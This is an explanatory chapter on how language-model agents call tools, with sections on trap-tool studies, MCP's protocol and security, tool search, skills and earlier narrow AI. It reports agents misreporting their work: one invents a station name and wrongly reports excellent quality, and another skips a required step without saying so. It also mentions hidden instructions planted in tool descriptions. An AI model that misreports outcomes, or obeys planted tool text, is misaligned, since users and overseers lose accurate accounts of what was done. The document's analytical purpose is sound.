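Intermediate rewards can also train the wrong behavior. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that simple rewards for each turn lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points. They solved this by checking recorded attempts to see which steps distinguished success from failure, then setting the rewards accordingly.

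### Needless calls, missed calls and invented arguments

Measured rates of needless calls range from almost none to more than a third, largely because researchers define "needless" differently. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested 19 models and included control questions that needed no tool. Most models, including all the closed commercial ones, called a tool on at most 1.61% of the control questions. Llama 3.1 models were the exception and often called one.

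*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines need relative to each model, so a calculator is unnecessary for any sum the model can do unaided. By this standard, Qwen3-8B made needless calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. But it is often sensible to use a calculator even for a sum one would probably get right, and the model may have no reliable way to predict which sums those are, so the figure is a better measure of wasted effort than of bad judgment.

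A tool call is harder to justify when every available tool is irrelevant. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of such cases on average, and that the rate among open models reached 37.5%.

Missed calls can do more damage than unnecessary ones, since the model then answers from memory or not at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports an extreme case in which Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when it had to reason before acting, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then produced no valid call. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated its need for tools, so an instruction to call them more or less often would correct one error and worsen the other.

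Invented arguments are hard to notice because the tool may run without an error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system in which a Qwen3-32B agent queried a database for faults at station "BOND-1", a name it had made up. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the bonding station had excellent quality, although that station had produced the most fault reports on the line that week. In a controlled test with free-text arguments, the model made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls. This is a small sample from one industrial setting. A simple remedy is a harness that accepts only valid station names, which would have rejected "BOND-1".

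*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) examined how models decide when to stop calling tools, using 300 attempts by each of several models that work with images. Training that rewarded only necessary evidence cut the share of calls that repeated earlier work from 13.5% to 1.0%. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common source of waste for every model.

### Tools designed as traps

A wrong choice of tool does not show why the model made it. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tried to find out by planting trap tools, each with one specific flaw. They tested eight models on 120 tasks, running each task with no traps, with traps selected for that task, and with all six types of trap. They did this three times with the tools in different orders, for a total of 8,640 runs.

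The table gives the share of tasks on which a model called each trap when the researchers had selected traps for the task. The six commercial models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Flaw in the tool | A choice from the study | Average of six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts of unneeded power | An "advanced" news search for ordinary earnings news | 21.6% | 19.7% |
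| Needs a login that its description omits | A private-file reader for a local note | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Covers only one special case | A fixed Mumbai forecast instead of the general forecast tool | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Returns old data under a similar name | A cached search for the latest exchange rate | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Carries an outdated version or date | A 2023 news archive for a current summit | 0.9% | 25.5% |
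| Requires a value the model lacks | A weather tool that needs an access key | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The commercial models mostly avoided tools whose descriptions contained a clear reason against them, such as an old date. Tools that were presented as better misled them much more often. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose `advanced_convert_units` over `convert_units`, and it chose this type of trap on 57.9% of the tasks that included one. Across all types of trap, the average share of a task's calls that went to traps ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Price and prestige did not reliably predict how well a model avoided traps, since GPT-4.1 did worse than Qwen3-8B, and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

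Anand and Chattaraj interpret each trapped call as a specific weakness in reasoning. This is convincing when the model calls an outdated tool, because the description included that information and the model acted as if it did not. It is less convincing for some of the other calls. A person asked for a Mumbai forecast might reasonably pick the Mumbai tool, and a model can hardly account for a login requirement that the description omits. Choosing the "advanced" converter could reflect a preference for grand claims or a belief that either tool would work.

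The researchers also toned down the descriptions, replacing phrases such as "research-grade accuracy" with "extended precision". GPT-4.1's rate of choosing boastful tools fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. The wording had some influence, but this change could not fully isolate its effect, because a boast is both a reason to distrust a tool and a reason to choose it. The same rate dropped to 28.6% when all six types were present, so a model's preference also depends on which other tools are available. The researchers observed only the models' choices, and two models could make the same choice for different reasons.

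After falling into a trap, the model succeeded in 52% of runs when it switched to a correct tool and in 16% when it did not.

### An internal direction that controls calling

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internals instead, mainly in Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought turned off. This model starts every tool call with the same special token, so it calls a tool when that token is the most likely first token of its output.

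The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb switched the model's behaviour, using 300 to look for the cause and holding back 200 for testing.

A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers. Gong and colleagues copied the list at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, from a "write" request into the matching "discuss" request. The model then called the tool in every test pair. Next they averaged the difference between the two lists over the 300 pairs:

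v = (1/300) Σᵢ (hᵢ,write − hᵢ,discuss)

where h is the list of numbers at that point. Adding v to the "discuss" requests raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" requests lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

The same direction also worked outside coding and with other verbs. After the researchers adjusted its strength, it switched calls on and off for web search, database queries and email. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. They found comparable directions in six other models, although the effects were weaker in some.

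In one model, the instructions for formatting a tool call create a tendency to make calls, and words such as "discuss" suppress it. Researchers had expected the word "write" to create that tendency. With the full prompt, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for an analysis request, such as one using "discuss". With only the formatting instructions left in the prompt, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request, and with only those instructions removed, it was close to zero. When the researchers disabled five of the internal features that most suppressed calls, the model called a tool on 25.5% of analysis requests.

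This may explain some needless calls. *To Call or Not to Call* found that several models used a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, including those where it did not help, as we would expect if models call a tool by default when one is available. The link is a conjecture, because Gong and colleagues did not measure whether the calls were necessary. Their paired requests differ in what the user wants done, so the direction may represent "the user wants action" and have little to do with the model's need for help.

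The experiment also covers only the first of the four decisions. For the dentist request, subtracting the direction might stop the model from making any call, but it would not explain why the model picked `move_appointment` over `send_message`, or where the model got the id.

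## How models are connected to many outside services

A developer could write the five tools for the dentist request directly into one assistant's harness, but doing the same for every assistant and every service takes far more work. If each of 10 applications needs a separate connector to each of 20 services, developers must write and maintain 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. If all 30 programs follow one protocol, each needs only one implementation of it, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30. Adding an eleventh application then takes one new implementation instead of 20 new connectors.

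The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages AI applications exchange with other programs to find and use their tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for separate connectors. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, describes the ideal case, in which the number of connectors needed is the sum of the applications and services rather than their product. In practice, developers still have to deal with different versions of the protocol, optional features and each service's login system.

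### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, which contains the harness. For each outside service, the host runs a client that handles the messages to that service. The server is the program that receives these messages and operates the service. It can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. In the dentist request, the user's assistant is the host, and it runs one client for the practice's booking server and another for a messaging server.

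A server can offer three kinds of thing:

- tools, such as `move_appointment`, which the host runs at the model's request;
- resources, such as the practice's price list, which the host can read as data;
- prompts, which are ready-made message templates that a user typically picks from a menu.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives the tool descriptions. The harness puts these in the context, as it does with the descriptions of its own tools. When the model writes a call, the host finds which server offers that tool, and the client sends that server a `tools/call` request. The model reads descriptions and writes calls as it would for any other tool, so it can use an MCP server without training on the protocol.

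### One request, and why it no longer needs a session

MCP's maintainers name each version of the specification after its date. Under version 2026-07-28, the request to move the appointment could look like this:

```text
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: move_appointment
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
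  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_appointment",
    "arguments": {
      "appointment_id": "apt_208",
      "new_start": "2026-10-13T15:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "my-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
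      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block identifies the protocol version, the client and any optional features the client supports. A server that holds private data would also require an access token in the headers, the lines above the JSON. The headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway, a program that stands in front of many servers, can direct or block calls without reading the JSON. Google (2026) explains that the server rejects a request whose headers and body do not match. Otherwise, a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body.

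In the previous version, a client using a remote server began with an `initialize` message. The server could reply with a session id, which the client had to attach to every later request. This suited a single client and a server on the same computer. But a large service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. If one copy held the session in memory and the next request reached a different copy, the request failed. To prevent this, operators had to keep sending each client to the same copy or make all the copies share session data. Google ran into this problem when deploying MCP servers in its cloud and helped lead the redesign. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer.

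Some tasks still require the server to remember something. For example, the practice might hold a slot for ten minutes while the user decides. The server can return an explicit handle, such as `hold_31`, in the tool's result, and the model passes it to `move_appointment` as an argument. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), published by the protocol's maintainers, reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But the model can miscopy or invent a handle, as the factory agent did with "BOND-1", so the server has to check that the hold exists and belongs to this user.

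The revision also changes how a server gets an answer from the user in the middle of a call. For example, a server changing tomorrow's appointment may need the user to accept the practice's fee for late changes. Earlier versions kept a connection open while the server waited for the answer. Now the server ends the call with the result type `input_required` and a question. The host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The client also sends back a block of state from the server's reply, so a different copy of the server can continue. In Google's example this block is ordinary text in a simple encoding, so a server that relies on it should sign it to detect if it has been altered.

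These changes broke compatibility with some existing software. The Model Context Protocol Blog acknowledges that migrating will take work, mainly for developers whose servers depended on session ids. The maintainers also deprecated three features, including one that lets a server request text from the client's model, but will keep them working for at least twelve months. According to ITmedia, application developers now have to manage the state that the protocol used to hold. A short handle takes up little of the context window, but intermediate results passed through the conversation can fill it.

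### From one company to a foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded. The donation put MCP's governance under a body that no single AI company owns, which matters to competitors whose products depend on MCP.

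MCP is clearly in wide use, but the available figures count downloads and do not show how many people use it. An automated system may download the same software kit every time it rebuilds a program. On the day of the July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol Blog reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of the main kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number above 400 million. By November Anthropic was claiming more than 700 million, which Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* says has not been independently verified.

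The July specification was still the latest in late November 2026. MCP's lead maintainers set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version and planned two releases a year after that (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). New features can also arrive between versions as extensions. One of these, Tasks, lets a server work on a long job in the background while the client checks its progress. On 24 November, Anthropic announced that Tasks and mid-call questions to the user were generally available (*MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026). An extension for transferring files was still at an early stage that month (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026, *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*).

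### What a shared protocol does not settle

MCP specifies the form of a tool description, but the server's developer writes the content. A valid description of `move_appointment` may omit the practice's fee for late changes. It may also contain hidden instructions to the model, or promotional claims like those that misled GPT-4.1 in Anand and Chattaraj's tests.

An accurate description of a tool can still leave out how to use it. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a support-ticket tool with a text field for the due date. The field accepts both "Nov 6, 2024" and "2024-11-06", but the service may support only one. In the company's own tests, adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

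The protocol also cannot verify that a server is trustworthy. Encryption and certificates can confirm which server the client has reached, but not what its operator does with the data or whether its results are true. Faults in the connecting software are a separate risk. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers, that could let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer.

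The server also has to identify whose authority the agent is acting under. If the practice's server uses one administrator account for every call and the model outputs a nonexistent id, `apt_209`, that happens to match a real booking, the server may move a stranger's appointment. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the server makes the call with the user's own permissions, the booking system can refuse to change an appointment that isn't theirs.

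Partee, Stevens and colleagues describe a gateway that works in this second way in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026). Their company, Arcade.dev, sells it. The gateway runs every call under the user's credentials, which it keeps out of the model's context. It also checks that the user has consented to the service and that the agent is allowed to use the tool. If the user hasn't consented, the gateway gives the model a link where the user can approve access.

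Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, acknowledge that MCP's authorization assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more requests come from cloud agents acting for an absent user. An agent may also need to pass on only part of its authority. A helper that writes to Maya, for instance, should be able to send a message but not change the booking, and each server needs a way to verify that limit. Standard methods for identifying agents and delegating authority are still on the roadmap. The maintainers also want wider use of Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a technique in which the client proves that it holds a secret key tied to its access token, so that a thief who stole only the token could not use it.

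### Protocols between agents

Other protocols, such as Agent2Agent, carry messages between agents that each choose their own next steps. If the dental practice had a scheduling agent, the user's assistant could send it "any afternoon next week, or early on Thursday" and receive a counter-offer. With MCP, the assistant would call `find_free_slots` and choose a slot itself.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols. All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample keep session state and combine different forms of content in their messages. Session state is useful in a negotiation, where an agent can understand "the later one" only by referring to an earlier message. MCP's core, by contrast, has moved away from session state.

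The boundary is not strict, because an MCP server can run an entire agent behind a single tool, and the Tasks extension gives that agent time to finish. Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure to combine the two kinds of protocol, but in the long term they expect several protocols to work in layers. They doubt that any single protocol can be the most versatile, the cheapest to run and the easiest to adopt at once.

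### The cost of a long list of tools

When services are easy to connect, users can connect more than the model needs for any one task. Anthropic gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens, or 27.5% of a 200,000-token context window, before the conversation starts. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their descriptions use. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, or 740 each, while Slack's 11 take about 21,000, or 1,900 each. Anthropic has also seen tool descriptions use 134,000 tokens, two thirds of the same window.

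A larger context window helps only up to a point. The 58 tools would take up 5.5% of a million-token window, but Arcade's catalogue of roughly 8,200 tools would not fit, since it comes to about 1.76 million tokens. Even when the list fits, similar names such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` make mistakes more likely.

The cost is lower than the token count suggests. The harness resends the descriptions each time it runs the model, but providers can cache the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge about a tenth of the normal price for it. Partee and colleagues therefore argue that developers should compare costs as well as token counts.

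### Searching for tools on demand

With tool search, the harness initially leaves most tool descriptions out of the context and gives the model a search tool instead. The model might search for "change a dental appointment" and receive full descriptions of the three to five closest matching tools. It then calls one of them as usual.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% saving, although the two figures imply 89%. In its own tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both results date from November 2025, and Anthropic has released several newer models since. The company recommends tool search when tool descriptions exceed 10,000 tokens and says it helps less with fewer than ten tools.

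The risk is that the search misses a tool the task needs. In Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, an independent comparison of search methods, the main measure is completeness. If R(q) is the set of tools that request q needs and Lₖ(q) is the first k results, then

completeness at k = share of requests for which R(q) ⊆ Lₖ(q)

The dentist request needs five tools. A search that returns four of them has found 80%, but still scores zero for completeness on this request. If a search found each needed tool 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four tools for a four-tool request only 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. Zhang observed a similar drop in a collection of 7,961 requests. Five search methods had a completeness at 10 of 58% to 67% when a request needed one tool, and 8% to 17% when it needed four or more.

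Zhang then tested more methods on two collections in which nearly every request needed several tools. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its 345 requests need a median of six tools each from a pool of 456. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from real MCP servers. The table shows the share of requests for which the first 16 results included every tool needed.

| Search method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls per search |
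|---|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Matching by meaning, better of two versions | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 |
| A model splits the request, then matching by meaning | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
| Following links between tools that feed each other | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
| A model browses apps, then their tools | 30.1% | 39.8% | Median of 31 and 38 |
| A ranking model trained on sample requests | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

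The two best methods on AppWorld have drawbacks. The trained ranking model needed 75 to 90 labelled requests for the same set of tools, and the browsing method took about five minutes per request. The browsing method usually found the tool a request named but missed the tools that supplied that tool's inputs. For the dentist request, this would mean finding `move_appointment` without `find_appointments`, leaving the model without an appointment id.

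Zhang tested how missing tools affect an agent by giving it the trained model's top 16 results for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the results included every necessary tool, and 2 of the 39 for which they didn't. Those 39 tasks might have been harder, so Zhang reran them with the correct tools, and the agent completed 26. Missing tools therefore account for most of the gap, though the agent failed 13 tasks even with the correct tools.

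Most of the methods in the table search once, using the user's own words. A model with a search tool can write its own queries and search again, which may explain why products do better than the methods in the table. Partee and colleagues tested Arcade's product with OpenAI's Codex, and the model's first search returned every tool it needed in 304 of 327 sessions. In nearly all the misses, the model had not searched for something it needed, and only one was a ranking error. But the searches covered only 100 tools, and the company was testing its own system.

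In these tests, search saved money but barely changed the success rate. Compared with a fixed list of the same 100 tools, input tokens fell by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude Code, and the total bill fell by 5.5% and 21.8%. The Codex saving was small enough to be due to chance. Codex had 276 successes with search and 273 with the fixed list, while Claude Code had 74 and 76. Codex tasks that took three or more searches used more input than the fixed list did, because every search adds another run of the model. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

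When a needed tool is missing, the model should report that it cannot do that part of the task. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives examples of small models that did not. In a simulated trading task without the `place_order` tool, the 8-billion-parameter model xLAM-2-8b wrote a complete `place_order` call. When the tool became available on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. In another task, Qwen3-8B had no tool for refuelling a car, so it skipped that step without reporting it and started the engine. A harness can reject calls to absent tools, but that check does not detect skipped steps.

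### Calling tools from code

Tool results also fill the context window. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model requests each person's expenses, receives more than 2,000 lines in total and has to add up the amounts itself. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a short program that fetches the records, computes the totals and prints the names of those over budget.

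The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. When the program calls a tool function, it pauses while the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the program instead of the model. Only the final output enters the model's context. In this example, the program reduces about 200 kilobytes of expense data to one kilobyte of results, and one run of the model can replace 20 or more.

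In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark for AI assistants.

The model cannot react to what the program reads. If one employee's expenses include the same hotel bill twice, the program adds both unless the model wrote code to handle duplicates. Anthropic advises against the method when the model should examine every intermediate result.

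### Skills: written procedures for using tools

Access to the right tools still leaves the model to work out how to use them together. A skill is a written procedure, often with supporting files, that the model loads when a task calls for it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, define it as

S = (M, R, C)

where M is the main instruction document, R is a set of resources such as templates or scripts, and C is the conditions under which the skill applies. The dental practice could write a skill for changing appointments. C would be that a patient wants to move a booking, and R might be the price list. M could tell the model to read the current booking, mention any late fee, offer the free times, and contact other people only after the practice has confirmed the change.

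Anthropic stores each skill in a folder with a main file called `SKILL.md`. According to VentureBeat, Claude first reads only the skills' names and short descriptions, then chooses which ones to open. This saves context much as tool search does, and it has a similar weakness, since the model may never open a skill with a vague description.

A tool call makes a program run, while loading a skill only adds text to the context. With the practice's skill but no booking tool, the model could explain how to change the appointment but not change it. If it had only the tool, it could make the change but might not mention the fee. Even with both, the model might skip a step in the instructions, so if the practice must always get the patient's consent to the fee, its server should request that consent during the call.

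Skills that contain scripts are harder to separate from tools. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* shows a skill that lists a company's slide colours and includes a script for updating a presentation. The skill supplies the instructions and the script, but the script runs only if the model calls a code-execution tool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* lists that tool as a requirement for using skills on its developer platform.

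Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reported that OpenAI had already adopted skills. Since 24 November 2026, MCP servers have been able to supply skills to Claude in a public beta. Cornelißen's *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (2026) explains that each skill comes with a list of its files, their sizes and their checksums, which are short codes computed from the contents. If a file changes, its checksum no longer matches that of the version the user approved.

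A matching checksum shows only that the file is the same, so an approved skill can still contain bad advice. Diario TI notes that service providers now influence how Claude uses their services, and that Anthropic's announcement did not explain how anyone reviews the instructions. A dental practice could use its skill to warn patients about the late fee, or to make the assistant recommend a whitening treatment with every booking.

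## What made earlier AI systems narrow

Software used outside services long before language models wrote tool calls. Voice assistants of the 2010s played songs, ordered taxis and changed calendar entries through other companies' services, but they could handle only the kinds of requests their developers had anticipated. A system is narrow if its builders fix its task, inputs and possible actions in advance. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes narrow AI as AI that can operate only in a limited domain, such as chess or driving, and adds that generality comes in degrees. Builders can limit a system's domain by fixing its inputs, possible actions, objective and test of success.

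### Two chess programs

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, had much of its chess knowledge built into its hardware. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a machine with 480 custom chess chips. On each chip, an 8 × 8 array of circuits generated the legal moves. The machine looked ahead through moves and replies, and the chips scored the resulting positions on about 8,000 features, such as king safety and trapped pieces. The engineers added some of these features because of problems they saw in Deep Blue's 1996 match loss to Kasparov. They could adjust how much each feature counted, but they could not add features to a finished chip, and adjusting the existing ones would not have enabled the machine to play draughts.

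AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ is the network's weights, p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program uses both outputs to decide which lines of play to examine. Training then adjusts θ to bring p closer to the moves the search preferred and v closer to the actual result. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

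DeepMind still had to fit parts of AlphaZero to each game. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, and the search program needs the rules of chess. Shogi, or Japanese chess, requires 9 × 9 grids and 11,259 moves, so the chess network cannot take a shogi position as input. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general and strong". This is true of the training procedure, which worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and each network played only that game.

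### Moving an appointment with intents and slots

Unlike a chess program, a voice assistant accepts any sentence, but it has to convert that sentence into one of a fixed list of intents, such as `move_appointment` or `send_message`. Each intent has slots for the details it needs. Amazon let outside companies define intents and slots for its assistant, Alexa, and connect them to their own services.

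Suppose a developer has connected such an assistant to the dental practice's booking service, and the user says, "Move my dentist appointment to Tuesday at three." After converting the speech to text, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. A classifier gives every intent on the list a probability and selects the highest, `move_appointment`.
2. A second model labels the words. It marks "dentist" as the `provider` slot and "Tuesday at three" as the `new_time` slot.
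3. Ordinary code converts "Tuesday at three" into a date and time.
4. If a required slot is empty, the assistant reads out a question the developer wrote for that slot, such as "What day and time would you like?"
5. The developer's code for `move_appointment` calls the booking service, and the assistant reads out a confirmation with the new time filled in.

The voice assistant could send the booking service the same message as a language-model agent, but its developer has already decided which calls follow from each intent and in what order.

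The full request, "Move my Thursday dentist appointment to next week and tell my sister", shows the first limitation. The assistant can handle "next week" because the developer foresaw that users might leave out the day and wrote a question asking for it. But if the classifier picks only one intent per sentence, the assistant moves the appointment without telling the sister. Developers could fix this by allowing two intents in one sentence.

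"Move my dentist appointment to a day when my sister can drive me" is harder. The classifier again picks `move_appointment`, probably with high confidence, but the sentence contains no date. The assistant asks what day the user would like, the user answers "Whichever day Maya's free", and the code that converts dates fails. It fails even if the assistant can read Maya's calendar, because the `new_time` slot can't hold a condition and nobody has written code to look up her free days and compare them with the dentist's openings. A developer could add an intent for this case, but "Move it to before my insurance runs out" would still fail.

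Requests that match nothing on the list cause a different problem. The classifier computes

P(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

where x is the sentence, z_c is the score for intent c, and the sum runs over the listed intents. The probabilities add up to 1 even if the user asks whether the practice has parking, so one intent always comes first. Developers therefore add an intent for "none of these", or a minimum probability below which the assistant apologises. If they set the minimum too low, the assistant carries out the wrong action, much as a grammar can push a language model from a malformed date to a valid but incorrect one.

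A language-model agent with access to both calendars could look up Maya's free days and the practice's openings, compare them and move the appointment without a programmer having written that sequence, but it could also make a mistake at any step.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero for chess | Intent-and-slot assistant | Tool-using language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A chess position and recent moves | 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers | Speech, reduced to an intent and its slots | Text, and often images, that fit in the context window |
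| Possible actions | Legal chess moves | Legal moves among 4,672 encoded ones | The code written for each intent | Text and calls to the available tools, in an order the model chooses |
| Objective | Reach positions that score well on features people chose | Maximise the expected result of the game | Complete the selected intent | Whatever the request asks for |
| Test of success | The rules of chess | The rules of chess | Filled slots and a confirmation from the service | Varies by task, and may not exist |

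Developers still choose the agent's tools. The larger change is that the user supplies the objective, which makes success harder to check. A chess program can determine from the rules whether it has won, but a harness has no general rule for determining whether the new time suits Maya.

### A general method and a general system

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), from 1957, had a general method. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains that the program compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and looked in a table for an operator, or possible action, that might reduce it. If it could not yet apply that operator, it set up a subgoal. For the dentist request, the difference might be that the appointment is on the wrong day. The table would link this difference to an operator that changes the booking. That operator needs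 an open slot, so finding one would become a subgoal.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to dentists, but a programmer would first have to decide how to represent a booking, write code that detects differences between two bookings, define the operators and fill in the table. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, calls this material a task environment. The general core of that version took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The task environment for symbolic logic took another 2,100, and the one for Missionaries and Cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle, took 900. No other task environments were complete in that version. Once the logic environment was in place, GPS could attempt many logic problems, but a programmer had to write a new environment for each new class of problem.

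Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is hard to classify as narrow. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. They converted text, images, button presses and arm movements into tokens, so the network could predict an action just as a language model predicts a word. They distinguish between using one trained network for many tasks, as Gato did, and using one network design but training it separately for each task. AlphaZero took the latter approach. On more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, Gato scored over half as well as an expert program trained for that task.

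Gato had trained on all 604 tasks, however. To test it on new ones, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of its training data. Ideally, they would have put demonstrations of a new task in the context, but the context held only 1,024 tokens. In the block-stacking task, two cameras each produce a 128 × 128 pixel image at every step, and Gato divides each image into 16 × 16 pixel patches, with one token per patch. At full size, the images would take up 128 tokens per step, so the context would hold at most eight steps, or 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt.

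The researchers therefore trained the weights further on demonstrations of each new task, which worked better for some tasks than others. On a boxing game, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any trained on other tasks first. But the earlier training helped a lot with the robot arm. All of Gato's stacking data had shown a red block going onto a blue one, and the researchers wanted it to put blue on green. They recorded 500 demonstrations over 2 hours and 45 minutes, and after further training Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A comparison network trained only on the new task succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts.

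Breadth also reduced performance at this size. A network with Gato's design that trained only on Atari games beat the average human score on 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, found that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. Gato was much broader than AlphaZero, which would count in its favor on some formal measures of generality, but a user could not give it a substantially new control task without retraining it.

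### Giving the task at the time of use

In the systems above, the weights or the code determine the task. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020, made it practical to put the task in the input. It computes

P_θ(y | D, x)

where θ is the weights, x is the new input, y is the output, and D is a set of instructions or examples in the context. The user changes the task by changing D, and θ stays the same.

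Suppose the dental practice wants to sort patients' messages into "call today" and "can wait". With earlier methods, it would usually collect many labelled messages and train a classifier. With GPT-3, it could sort them without training anything, by writing three messages with their labels, adding a fourth without one, and letting the model continue the text. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change and the effect disappears when the examples leave the context. They disagree about how much the model learns from the examples and how much it only uses them to identify a pattern it saw in training.

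GPT-3 could do this partly because a text example may need only a few dozen tokens, while Gato's demonstrations were too long to fit in its context. GPT-3's results depended heavily on how people wrote the examples. Developers later trained models to follow plain instructions, so that a request alone would often be enough. Tool descriptions work the same way, since the description of `move_appointment` and the condition about Maya's free days are both part of D. In the voice assistant, both would have required a developer's work before the user spoke.

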